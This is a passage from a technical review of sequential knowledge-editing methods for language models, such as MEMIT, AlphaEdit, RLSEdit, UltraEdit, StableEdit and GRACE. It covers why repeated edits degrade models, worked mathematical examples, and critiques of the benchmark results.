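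The damage from a typical edit does not easily explain gradual decline. If every edit raised perplexity by 0.008%, the median in this test, 1,000 edits would raise it by only about 8%. The damage from successive edits must therefore grow faster than this, at least for an editor like MEMIT, where no single edit disables the model. A test that resets the model after each edit cannot detect such growth.

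Caddeo and colleagues reverted edits by making a second edit with the original answer as its target, rather than by restoring the old weights. This worked on 99.9% of prompts, and in GPT-J it raised locality from 79.0% to 83.9%. But it could also make a rare failure much worse. GPT-J's largest increase in perplexity was about 1,200-fold after editing and 1.2 million-fold after reverting. Restoring a stored copy of the original weights is a safer way to undo an edit.

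### A thousand edits with free answers

The scoring in many of these tests is lenient. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models by having them write their answers freely and using another language model to judge them. Its benchmark, QAEdit, draws on three sets of general-knowledge questions, and the sequential test used 1,000 questions that all three of the paper's models had answered wrongly. The tests used r-ROME instead of the original ROME, so mismatched keys cannot explain its results. FT-M is fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights can move, and WISE keeps its edits in a side memory. The table gives percentage scores after 1,000 single edits.

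| Editor | Llama 2 7B: reliability | locality | Mistral 7B: reliability | locality | Llama 3 8B: reliability | locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 20.4 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| r-ROME | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRACE | 1.5 | 100 | 1.8 | 100 | 2.2 | 100 |
| WISE | 19.5 | 18.4 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

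Yang and colleagues report an average reliability of 9.3% for the methods other than FT-M, but their figures give that average only if FT-M is included. Without it, the average is about 2.8%. FT-M was clearly the most reliable method, averaging 40.5%, but it changed most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. GRACE left most unrelated answers unchanged, but its reliability was near zero. This is partly due to the switch to free answers, because GRACE also scored only 1–2% on QAEdit after a single edit.

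r-ROME's collapse here contrasts sharply with the 97.9% reliability that Gupta and colleagues reported after 5,000 edits. Some of the gap comes from scoring, since the 97.9% required only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. When Yang and colleagues fed their models the correct earlier tokens, r-ROME's reliability after 1,000 CounterFact edits was between 27% and 48%. The models also differ, so scoring may not account for all of the gap.

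Yang and colleagues applied up to 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of different sizes. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, and much worse with smaller batches, which require more updates. FT-M did best with one edit at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that FT-M lowers the average loss over a batch and may neglect individual facts, while MEMIT computes a target for each fact before combining them. Neither editor reached 30% on 1,000 edits at any batch size, and MEND scored zero at every size they tried.

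In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues split 100 facts into five batches of 20 and retested every earlier batch after each MEMIT update. Reliability on the first batch started high and fell sharply as more batches were added. Reliability right after editing was also lower for each new batch than for the one before. Lin and colleagues had also seen forgetting, but in their tests MEMIT's newest edits kept succeeding.

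### Do the weights drift too far?

Gupta and colleagues offer the simplest explanation. A transformer's layers learn to work together during training, and each edit moves one or a few of them further from the weights the others were trained to work with. With both ROME and MEMIT, they found that the distance between the edited and original weights grew steadily, then jumped when the model collapsed. Lin and colleagues also name this growing distance as the main cause of the damage.

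Every edit moves the weights, so their distance from the original values would grow even if it did no harm. r-ROME provides better evidence that very large updates break models, because it comes close to a controlled experiment. Correcting the keys made the updates far smaller, and the sudden collapses disappeared.

In Gupta and colleagues' tests, capped fine-tuning forgot nearly all of its earlier edits even though its updates stayed small. The number of new facts also cannot fully explain the breakdown, since MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single update and the model could still write normal text.

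### Interference between overlapping keys

Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, look for the cause in the keys. ROME's update for one key also shifts the output for any other key that overlaps with it. Hu and colleagues add these shifts up over a sequence. After n edits, the output for another key k′ has moved by

Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ), where pᵢ = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ is the matrix just before edit i. The key k′ can belong to an original fact or to an earlier edit. For an earlier edit, the sum includes only later edits, so the oldest edits accumulate the most interference. If every pᵢ were zero, editing could continue forever without loss.

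The two keys from the MALMEN section show how a later edit can erase an earlier one. An edit with the key (1, 0) should raise the output by 1, and an edit with the key (1, 1) should lower it by 1. In this example, the output starts at zero for both keys, and C is the identity.

1. The edit for (1, 0) adds the shift (1, 0). This also raises the output for (1, 1) to 1.
2. The edit for (1, 1) must now bring that output from 1 down to −1, so it adds the shift (−1, −1).
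3. The total shift is (0, −1). The output for (1, 1) is −1, as requested, but the output for (1, 0) is back to zero.

The newest edit works perfectly but the older one is lost, as Lin and colleagues found with MEMIT. A batch editor given both requests together can choose the shift (1, −2), which satisfies both. Editing in sequence loses this advantage. Standard MEMIT uses C₀ to protect the keys of ordinary text, but it does not add the keys of earlier edits to that matrix, so nothing specifically protects them from the next update. This would explain why MEMIT did best with a single batch.

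Hu and colleagues measured how much real keys overlap by computing p for all pairs of 128 CounterFact subjects, in every layer of models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and GPT-J families. Most values were close to zero, but every layer had some large ones. Larger models had less overlap than smaller ones of the same family, which fits the finding that larger Pythia models withstood ROME better.

Hu and colleagues found that p was 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer for two Russian writers, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. The value was also 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". They suggest that the model treats the facts in each pair as closely related.

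This may simply be because GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, so its first feed-forward block receives only the current token. Two names that end in the same token therefore have identical keys there. Both surnames end in "ovsky" and both version numbers end in ".1". Editing methods normally change later layers, where the rest of the name can affect the key, so such extreme overlap should be less common there.

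Hu and colleagues conclude that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits and eventually destroys the model. But they found that the values of p average about zero, so many contributions should cancel. If their signs were random, the total would grow roughly with the square root of the number of edits, and 100 edits would do about 10 times the damage of one. Edits to related subjects might cancel less. Their main experiments measured overlap between keys, not the collapse of edited models, so they do not show how fast the damage grows. Overlap convincingly explains forgetting, but the case that it also causes collapse is weaker.

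### Fragile directions

Ren and colleagues propose a theory of why a small change to the weights might do disproportionate harm. A layer's outputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the output equally in every direction, the shift is tiny compared with the normal variation in a high-variance direction but may be huge compared with that in a low-variance one.

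To measure this, they collect a layer's outputs for n inputs, subtract the average, and find the main directions of variation by singular value decomposition. Each direction has a singular value σ, and the typical size of the outputs along it is σ/√n. If an edit moves the output by ε along that direction, the relative change is

R = ε / (σ/√n) = √n·ε/σ

Suppose n = 10,000 and an edit causes a shift of ε = 0.00001. In a weak direction with σ = 0.001, the typical size is σ/√n = 0.00001, so R = 1 and the edit moves the output by as much as it normally varies. In a strong direction with σ = 300, the typical size is 3, and the same shift gives an R of about 0.000003.

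The theory rests on these assumptions:

- The outputs vary very unevenly, with some directions carrying almost no variation.
- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect.
- The main directions stay roughly the same during a short run of edits.

If successive edits also push the same way along a weak direction, R grows in proportion to their number.

Ren and colleagues provide evidence for the first assumption in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the largest singular value in a layer was between 4 million and 128 million times the smallest. Ratios this large are near the limit of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding error may account for some of the smallest values. The third assumption is least accurate for the weak directions, where the theory most depends on it. Ren and colleagues found that these directions drift rapidly as edits accumulate. They argue that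 this drift makes real damage worse than the theory predicts, but it also makes the formula inaccurate for long sequences of edits.

A large R does not show that anything important has changed. Directions with almost no variation may carry almost no information, and Ren and colleagues say explicitly that they don't assume these directions carry more. They also report that a single edit often raises R above 1 in many directions. Since most single edits barely affect a model's predictions, at least in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an R above 1 is probably often harmless.

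To relate R to the edited model's behaviour, they compared the median R with the model's scores at successive points in a sequence of edits. The table gives the rank correlation between R and reliability for each editor, where −1 would mean that reliability always fell as R rose.

| Editor | Correlation with reliability | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | −0.96 | < 0.001 |
| ROME | −0.86 | 0.003 |
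| WISE | −0.77 | 0.016 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.60 |

Judging by the p-values, each correlation appears to rest on only nine points. Both quantities change as edits accumulate, so anything else that grows steadily over the sequence, such as the distance from the original weights, would correlate with reliability about as well. A better test would compare edits that move the weights equally far but differ in R. Ren and colleagues themselves call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

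The correlation for AlphaEdit, a weight editor that restricts the directions of its updates, is too weak to distinguish from chance. AlphaEdit stayed reliable over the sequence, so there was little decline for R to predict.

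## Can changes to the weights be kept stable over very long sequences?

A long run of edits can move a layer's weights very far. In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) applied 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 7B in sequence and tracked the norm (the overall size) of the edited weights. It rose from 117 to 122 over the first 100 edits, but reached 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. Much of this movement seems unnecessary, because setting 80% of the update entries to zero did not hurt the edits.

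Later weight editors limit the damage in different ways. AlphaEdit confines each update to directions that existing keys do not use. RLSEdit refits the matrix to all the edits so far, with penalties for moving away from the original. RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit use running statistics to rescale the signals behind each update. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this lifelong normalisation in *More Edits, More Stable*.

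### AlphaEdit and the null space

MEMIT minimises the errors on old and new facts together, so its update is always a compromise between the two. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts the update so that ideally it cannot change the outputs for old keys.

An update Δ leaves every old output unchanged if ΔK₀ = 0. This is possible when the old keys leave some directions of the input space unused, which together form the null space. To find the null space, Fang and colleagues compute K₀K₀ᵀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and take its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the old keys along that eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no old key has a component in that direction. If the columns of E are the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues, the matrix P = EEᵀ removes the part of any key that lies outside the null space.

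AlphaEdit uses ΔP in place of Δ and drops the term for old facts, since the projection is supposed to protect them. Let the columns of Kₚ be the keys of all earlier edits. The problem becomes

minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The second term keeps the update small and the third discourages changes to earlier edits. Setting the derivative to zero, with R = V − WK as before, gives

ΔP = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

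For comparison, Fang and colleagues write MEMIT's update for a sequence as RKᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + KKᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹. P does not depend on the new facts, so AlphaEdit computes it only once.

The table shows their results after 2,000 edits in batches of 100, in percent.

| Model and editor | CounterFact: reliability | generalisation | locality | zsRE: reliability | generalisation | locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
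| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 31.9 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 34.6 | 31.3 | 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 27.4 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 30.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 28.3 |

AlphaEdit helped greatly on Llama 3, where MEMIT had broken down, and modestly on GPT-J, where MEMIT had not. Even with AlphaEdit, locality on Llama 3's CounterFact questions fell by 22 points, so its projection does not fully protect unrelated facts.

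### Why the null space leaks

In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues therefore count every direction with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 as part of the null space. Old keys still have a small component along these directions, and the change in their outputs can be as large as this bound allows:

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ 0.01 ‖ΔP‖²

The same bound holds for the sum of all updates, so the leak can grow as the total shift grows.

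The two-input layer from the ROME section shows this on a small scale. Suppose the old keys are (2, 0.05) and (2, −0.05), so that K₀K₀ᵀ = diag(8, 0.005). The second eigenvalue is below the cut-off, so P = diag(0, 1). With W equal to the identity, k = (1, 1), v = (1, 3) and no earlier edits, AlphaEdit's update is [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. The output for k moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2), halfway to its target, and the old outputs move by only 0.05. If later edits made the weight change in this direction 100 times as large, the old outputs would move by 5, which is more than their original size. Ma and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's updates to Llama 3 8B grew steadily over 20,000 zsRE edits, and this growth loosens the bound.

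A stricter cut-off would reduce the leak but leave fewer directions for edits. It also would not protect facts missing from the Wikipedia sample. The keys of neighbouring subjects may well share the free directions used by an edit, which would explain the loss of locality on CounterFact. Earlier edits are not guaranteed to be preserved either, because the term with Kₚ only penalises changes to them.

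In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the original code and got almost the same reliability, generalisation and locality, though they could not reproduce the scores for generated text. They then extended the sequence to 10,000 edits, testing after every 1,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the most Fang and colleagues had tried, and degraded after about 5,000. Long sequences also reduced the models' general abilities and weakened their refusals of unsafe requests.

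AlphaEdit's advantage was also uneven across newer models. On Llama 3.2 1B, 2,000 CounterFact edits reached 91.7% reliability but lowered locality from 85.1% to 60.0%. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the unevenness to differences in architecture, such as Phi-3's merging of weight matrices that the code is written to access separately.

### RLSEdit: refitting every edit at a constant cost

The previous section showed how a later edit can erase an earlier one that a batch editor would have kept. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, recover this advantage by treating the whole sequence as a single least-squares problem. After t batches, their editor RLSEdit looks for the matrix W that solves

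minimise Σᵢ ‖WKᵢ − Vᵢ‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖WK₀ − V₀‖²

The sum covers every batch so far, from i = 1 to t. The second term penalises distance from the original weights W₀, and the third penalises changes to the outputs for a sample of old keys. Every term is a soft penalty, so neither the edits nor the old facts hold exactly.

Solving this from scratch after every batch would mean inverting the large matrix λ²I + μ²K₀K₀ᵀ + ΣKᵢKᵢᵀ each time. But a new batch with u keys adds only KKᵀ, which has a rank of at most u. RLSEdit therefore keeps the inverse, M, and corrects it with the Woodbury identity, a formula for updating an inverse after a low-rank change. With primes marking values from before the batch,

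F = M′K and H = I + KᵀF

M = M′ − FH⁻¹Fᵀ

W = W′ + (V − W′K)KᵀM

H is a u × u matrix, so for a batch of 100 keys the editor solves a 100 × 100 system. M and W contain all the information the editor needs about earlier edits and stay the same size, so the thousandth batch takes as much computation as the first. Wang and colleagues measured updates 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as AlphaEdit's.

The earlier example with two conflicting edits shows what M does. The first edit has the key (1, 0) and should raise the output by 1. The second has the key (1, 1) and should lower it by 1. Take λ² = 0.1, μ = 0 and original weights of zero:

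1. At the start, M = diag(10, 10). The first edit changes W to (0.91, 0) and M to diag(0.91, 10).
2. The small first entry of M now marks that direction as occupied, so the second edit mostly uses the other one. It changes W to (0.76, −1.60).

The outputs for the two keys are now 0.76 and −0.84. ROME-style edits in sequence gave 0 and −1, losing the first edit completely.

RLSEdit is closer to MEMIT than its derivation suggests. Written out, its update is

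RKᵀ(λ²I + μ²K₀K₀ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

RLSEdit uses the sequential form of MEMIT given by Fang and colleagues, but weights the old keys and adds a λ²I term. On Qwen2.5 7B, the best setting was λ = 0, which removes the added term. Much of RLSEdit's advantage over standard MEMIT may therefore come simply from keeping the keys of earlier edits.

Wang and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, using three random seeds. The table gives average scores, all in percent except fluency.

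| Model and editor | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 323 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.8 | 64.5 | 39.7 | 342 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 490 |
| RLSEdit | 89.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 | 616 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 53.1 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 532 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7 | 56.5 | 45.2 | 325 |
| AlphaEdit | 94.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 624 |
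| RLSEdit | 94.5 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 626 |

On Llama 3, RLSEdit was clearly the best editor. On Qwen2.5, where AlphaEdit had not collapsed, the two were about level. RLSEdit also reached 81.2% reliability on zsRE with Llama 3, compared with 70.0% for AlphaEdit and about 1% for MEMIT. It preserved general knowledge, mathematics and coding ability better than the other editors. AlphaEdit kept up at first, but its scores then dropped.

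RLSEdit still forgets some early edits. After all 10,000 edits to Llama 3, reliability was 71.2% on the first 500 edits, compared with 89.9% on the whole set. Random guessing would score about 50% on this benchmark.

The theory does not guarantee stability over an unlimited sequence either. Wang and colleagues prove bounds on how far the weights and the old outputs can move, but both bounds can grow with every edit. With fixed λ and μ, the penalties also have less effect as the sum over edits grows. Raising λ and μ as edits accumulate would offset this, but it would change the matrix in nearly every direction at once, so the low-compute correction to M would no longer work.

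### Lifelong normalisation

MALMEN uses a trained hypernetwork to turn each edit's gradient into a desired change, then merges the changes by ridge regression. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ridge regression but replaces the hypernetwork with simple rescaling. For each edit, it joins the key k and the gradient g at the answer's position into one vector z. It then rescales each entry of z by subtracting that entry's running mean m and dividing by its running standard deviation σ.

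To update these statistics, UltraEdit needs only the number of edits so far (N), the mean, and the sum of squared deviations Q. Let a new batch contain n edits with mean z̄, and let primes again mark the old values. Then

N = N′ + n and δ = z̄ − m′

m = m′ + (n/N)δ

Q = Q′ + n·Var(z) + (N′n/N)δ²

σ² = Q/(N − 1)

Suppose one entry of z is 1 and 3 in the first batch, so m′ = 2 and Q′ = 2. In the second batch it is 5 and 7, which have a mean of 6 and a variance of 1. Then δ = 4, m = 4 and Q = 2 + 2 + 16 = 20, the same m and Q as if all four values had been processed together. The standard deviation is 2.58, so the value 7 becomes (7 − 4)/2.58, or about 1.16.

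Writing k̃ and g̃ for the normalised key and gradient, UltraEdit asks for the change

d = −η‖k̃‖² g̃

where η sets the step size. It then merges these changes with MALMEN's formula, using the original keys and λ = 1:

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + I)⁻¹

UltraEdit needs neither a trained network nor a search for target values. On Llama 3 8B it took 0.07 seconds per edit, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit.

This method is stable even though it stores no keys from old facts or earlier edits. Gu and colleagues explain this by arguing that normalisation makes the matrix of old keys close to the identity, which would turn MEMIT's formula into theirs. But their solution uses the original keys, not the normalised ones, so the argument does not apply to it. In StableEdit, Ma and colleagues removed the factor ‖k̃‖², the only place where normalised keys appear, and scores changed by only 0.47 points on average. The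 benefit must therefore come mainly from normalising the gradients.

StableEdit makes two additions to UltraEdit. It begins with a warm-up of 2,000 extra edits (20,000 for the longest runs) to get reliable statistics. It also replaces the entry-by-entry rescaling of gradients with full whitening,

g̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(g − m)

where Σ is the running covariance matrix. Whitening removes correlations between entries as well as differences in scale. It raises the time per edit to 0.10 seconds.

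RLEdit, the editor in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025), still uses a hypernetwork, usually a small one with four layers, but trains it by reinforcement learning over whole sequences of edits. The hypernetwork proposes a weight change for the model's current state, and its reward depends on how well the edits work, while also counting earlier edits and unrelated facts. Unlike MALMEN's, it therefore learns from models that already contain edits. MALMEN and MEND use the same kind of normalisation but still fail in most long sequences, so normalisation alone is not enough.

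### Are the updates nearly orthogonal and bounded?

Ma and colleagues split each gradient into a part shared across edits and a part specific to one fact. The shared part is dangerous because it pushes the weights in the same direction every time. If 1,000 updates of length 1 point in the same direction, the total shift has length 1,000. If they are orthogonal, the total shift is only about 32, the square root of 1,000. Subtracting the running mean removes most of the shared part.

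Their theorem shows that less of the common part remains as the estimate of the mean improves, and that the expected squared size of the specific part stays below a fixed limit. It also shows that the expected overlap between two updates approaches zero if the facts' specific directions are unrelated. Related facts can still interfere with each other.

Orthogonal updates do not rule out forgetting, even for unrelated facts. The overlap of two single-edit updates gkᵀ and g′k′ᵀ is (g·g′)(k·k′), which is zero whenever the gradients are orthogonal, however similar the keys are. A later update could then still change the output for an earlier key, but in a different direction. Limiting the size of each update also doesn't limit the total change to the weights, which keeps growing with the number of edits.

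The measurements fit the theorem. Over 20,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, the cosine similarity between consecutive updates stayed close to zero for both StableEdit and UltraEdit. This comparison covers only neighbouring batches, so it does not show whether updates far apart share a direction.

### Why early edits can help later ones

Ma and colleagues found that, with lifelong normalisation, earlier edits helped later ones, although one would expect each edit to leave less room for the next. Edits in the second half of a sequence worked better after the full run than after a run that skipped the first half.

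Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the first batches give only a rough estimate of how gradients are distributed, which makes the rescaling inaccurate. Each further batch improves the estimate for later edits. An experiment supports this explanation over the alternative that early edits move the weights to a better place. When they replaced the warm-up with 100 examples that updated the statistics but not the weights, scores changed by only 0.52 points on average, and the result still beat UltraEdit in 22 of 27 comparisons. Warming up on medical facts before editing general ones also worked nearly as well as using matching data.

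The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Edits arrive independently from one fixed distribution.
- Gradients change smoothly as the weights change, and their covariance stays within fixed limits in every direction.
- The true mean and covariance of the gradients drift less and less, by an amount that falls faster than 1/t at step t.
- Certain quantities in the update formula have finite fourth moments, which rules out very frequent extreme values.

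The proof depends mainly on the assumption that drift dies away. Ma and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing loop in which good statistics keep updates bounded, which in turn keeps the statistics good, but bounded updates only guarantee bounded drift. The researchers can't observe the true drift, so they show that the running estimates change less and less over time. However, each new batch makes up a smaller share of a running average, so this measurement would look much the same even if the true mean kept drifting.

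Ma and colleagues tested the assumption of a fixed distribution by making 20,000 edits from one dataset and then switching abruptly to 400 from zsRE. On those 400, StableEdit's reliability was 89.5% and UltraEdit's was 79.1%. Without the switch, StableEdit's was 93.3%. This suggests that StableEdit does not depend strictly on the assumption, though one switch is a mild test.

### What the ablation shows

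Ma and colleagues removed each part of StableEdit in turn and tested the result on Mistral 7B with WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of real changes to Wikidata. The table also includes the unedited model's scores, and all scores are percentages.

| Version | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableEdit | 78.9 | 72.6 | 47.4 | 37.2 |
| No warm-up | 77.0 | 71.1 | 46.8 | 36.1 |
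| No whitening | 75.1 | 69.6 | 45.5 | 35.3 |
| No normalisation | 39.1 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 29.9 |
| Unedited model | 39.1 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 29.9 |

Ma and colleagues describe the result without normalisation as a dramatic collapse, but the scores are those of the unedited model, so the edits had no effect. Raw gradients are tiny, and the step size, about one millionth, suits normalised ones. Ma and colleagues also report that the updates shrank almost to nothing. The same happened in Gu and colleagues' ablation of UltraEdit, where the scores without normalisation match the average of the unedited models. Neither experiment shows that normalisation prevents collapse, since neither group seems to have raised the step size to compensate for the smaller gradients.

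In another, more informative test, Gu and colleagues kept normalisation but stopped updating its statistics. Average reliability on zsRE fell from 84.5% to 1.1%, far below the unedited models' 36.1%. Outdated statistics ruin the model, so it is important to track the gradients as they change.

### Comparison at 17,000 to 20,000 edits

Ma and colleagues compared editors on sequences of about 17,000 edits for WikiBigEdit and 20,000 for the other datasets, applied in batches of 100. UltraEditBench is a set of more than two million questions that Gu and colleagues generated from Wikidata. The table gives generalisation in percent.

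| Editor | Llama 3 8B: zsRE | FEVER | WikiBigEdit | UltraEditBench | Mistral 7B: zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.83 | 0.02 | 35.46 | 26.40 | 43.55 |
| MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0 |
| MALMEN | 3.07 | 92.44 | 0 | 34.18 | 1.06 |
| AlphaEdit | 81.15 | 6.14 | 54.68 | 3.16 | 0 |
| RLEdit | 89.62 | 89.93 | 70.00 | 78.65 | 67.60 |
| UltraEdit | 87.36 | 91.93 | 73.49 | 81.28 | 80.80 |
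| StableEdit | 88.38 | 94.47 | 75.98 | 85.46 | 82.93 |

RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit work well in every test, and the differences between them are small on Llama 3. AlphaEdit works well on zsRE but fails on FEVER and UltraEditBench. MALMEN fails on zsRE but works well on FEVER. That success did not carry over to GPT-J, where it generalised to only 1.25% of rewordings.

FEVER is an odd test for this purpose. Guessing between its two labels should score about 50%, so the unedited model's score of almost zero suggests that it doesn't answer with the expected labels. Some of the improvement must come from learning to use those labels.

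Results for the weaker editors depend heavily on who ran them. Ma and colleagues report 86.1% reliability for AlphaEdit on zsRE with Llama 3, while Gu and colleagues report 74.3%. For RLEdit on FEVER with GPT-J, they report 97.3% and 14.3% respectively. AlphaEdit's zero scores on Mistral may also reflect settings that Fang and colleagues chose for other models.

Both papers score mainly by token match, which is why unedited Llama 3 and Mistral can already get 37% and 44% on zsRE. As with MALMEN, garbled answers can still score well. After UltraEdit's changes, Llama 3 gave a birthplace as "malwet" instead of "kuwet". Gu and colleagues also had the models answer zsRE questions freely and used another language model to judge the answers. By this measure, UltraEdit's reliability on Mistral fell from 85.3% to 24.5%. On Llama 3 it fell from 90.1% to 52.9%, below AlphaEdit's 58.5%, although UltraEdit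 kept its lead on unrelated questions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that token matching may not show whether an edit has worked, but leave the matter to future work.

### Half a million edits and beyond

Ma and colleagues continued testing UltraEdit and StableEdit on WikiBigEdit up to about 500,000 edits. Across four models, StableEdit then generalised to 63.0–67.8% of rewordings and UltraEdit to 57.2–65.6%. On Llama 3, StableEdit's generalisation fell from 76.0% after 17,000 edits to 66.9%, a small loss for almost 30 times as many edits. On Qwen2.5 7B, UltraEdit's performance dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits, while StableEdit's was much steadier.

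The longest runs used two million edits from UltraEditBench. RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit stayed stable on Mistral and Llama 3, and StableEdit usually performed best. Gu and colleagues report these percentages for UltraEdit on Llama 3.

| Edits | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| 20,000 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 68.7 |
| 2,000,000 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |

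Locality, measured here as accuracy on questions unrelated to the edit, nearly tripled. Preserving old answers could not have raised it. After two million edits, the model scored almost as well on the supposedly unrelated questions as on rewordings of the edits themselves. Either many of those questions ask about facts that other edits inserted, or the model has learned what answers in this dataset look like. The second explanation is plausible because most answers are one or two words long, such as "politician" or "community", and token matching gives credit for the right format. Scores on facts that no edit covers would show how much of the 79% reflects stored facts.

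The evidence on general ability comes from shorter sequences. Ma and colleagues tested Llama 3 on five tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, during a sequence of 30,000 edits. Scores stayed close to the unedited model's with StableEdit and were largely preserved with UltraEdit and RLEdit, but fell quickly with the other editors. Gu and colleagues found almost no change in MMLU scores after 20,000 UltraEdit edits. These tests require the model to give a label or choose between given answers, so they would not reveal damage to longer writing or step-by-step mathematics.

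The new facts are also much less useful for reasoning than for direct recall. WikiBigEdit's two-step questions require the model to combine two facts through an entity that the question doesn't name. On Mistral, StableEdit raised reliability from 39% to 79%, but accuracy on these questions only from 30% to 37%. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 recalled 63% of the edits when asked directly but answered only 0.01% of the two-step questions correctly.

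## How does GRACE store edits without changing the weights?

Every weight editor has to fit old and new facts into the same matrix. GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing), a memory editor, leaves that matrix unchanged and keeps a separate list of exceptions. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for models already in use, where errors turn up one at a time. Each edit requires only the input that the model got wrong and the right answer, without rewordings, a training set for a hypernetwork or a sample of old keys.

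### A lookup table beside one layer

GRACE attaches to a single layer, which in the original experiments was a linear layer inside a feed-forward block. Its list of exceptions is called a codebook, and each entry holds a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a radius εᵢ. Keys and values are the same kinds of vector as in ROME, but GRACE stores each pair instead of adjusting the weight matrix W to map the key to the value.

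When an input reaches the layer as a vector k, GRACE finds the nearest stored key, measured by Euclidean distance, and applies a simple rule:

output = vᵢ if ‖k − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and Wk otherwise

A GRACE edit completely replaces the output inside the radius and has no effect outside it, whereas a ROME edit shifts the output for every overlapping key.

In a GPT model, GRACE takes k from the last token of the prompt and replaces the output only there. Tokens generated afterwards can pick up the change through attention in the layers above. For classifiers, Hartvigsen and colleagues copy the value to every token, which gives the value more control over the result.

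Like MALMEN, GRACE takes its keys from a token that can attend to the whole prompt, so it should also handle several facts about one subject better than MEMIT does. The drawback is that its keys also change when someone rephrases the question.

GRACE finds the value by running up to 100 steps of gradient descent on the loss for the new answer, with the model's weights fixed. The search resembles ROME's but has no penalty for changing how the model describes the subject, because the value affects nothing outside its radius.

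### Adding, widening and splitting entries

A new entry starts with a standard radius, ε₀, which the user chooses. Before adding an entry, GRACE measures the distance d from the new input to the nearest key. If d is greater than εᵢ + ε₀, the two regions would not overlap, and GRACE adds the entry. If they would overlap, the next step depends on whether the two edits have the same answer.

Suppose the codebook holds one key with radius 1, and ε₀ is also 1. A new key's region then overlaps the existing key's region if the two keys are up to 2 apart.

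- **Distance 3:** GRACE adds a new entry with radius 1, whatever its answer.
- **Distance 1.5, same answer:** GRACE adds no entry. It widens the existing radius to 1 + 1 = 2, so that the old value now covers the new input as well.
- **Distance 1.5, different answer:** GRACE adds a new entry and gives both keys a radius of half the distance between them, 0.75.

These rules can make GRACE forget earlier edits. Suppose it has widened a key's radius to 2 to cover a rewording at distance 1.5, and then an edit with a different answer arrives at distance 1.5 on the other side of the key. The old key's radius drops to 0.75, and the rewording falls outside it. An edit with its own entry is safer because its distance from its key is zero.

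Even that protection fails if someone edits the same prompt twice. Suppose Messi leaves Inter Miami and a user enters his new club. The prompt is the same, so the distance between the two entries is zero, and because their answers differ, the rule gives both a radius of zero. Taken literally, the published algorithm applies neither entry, and the model answers Paris Saint-Germain again. A working system would need a separate rule for replacing an old value.

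### The original experiments

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three models, correcting mistakes that the models really made.

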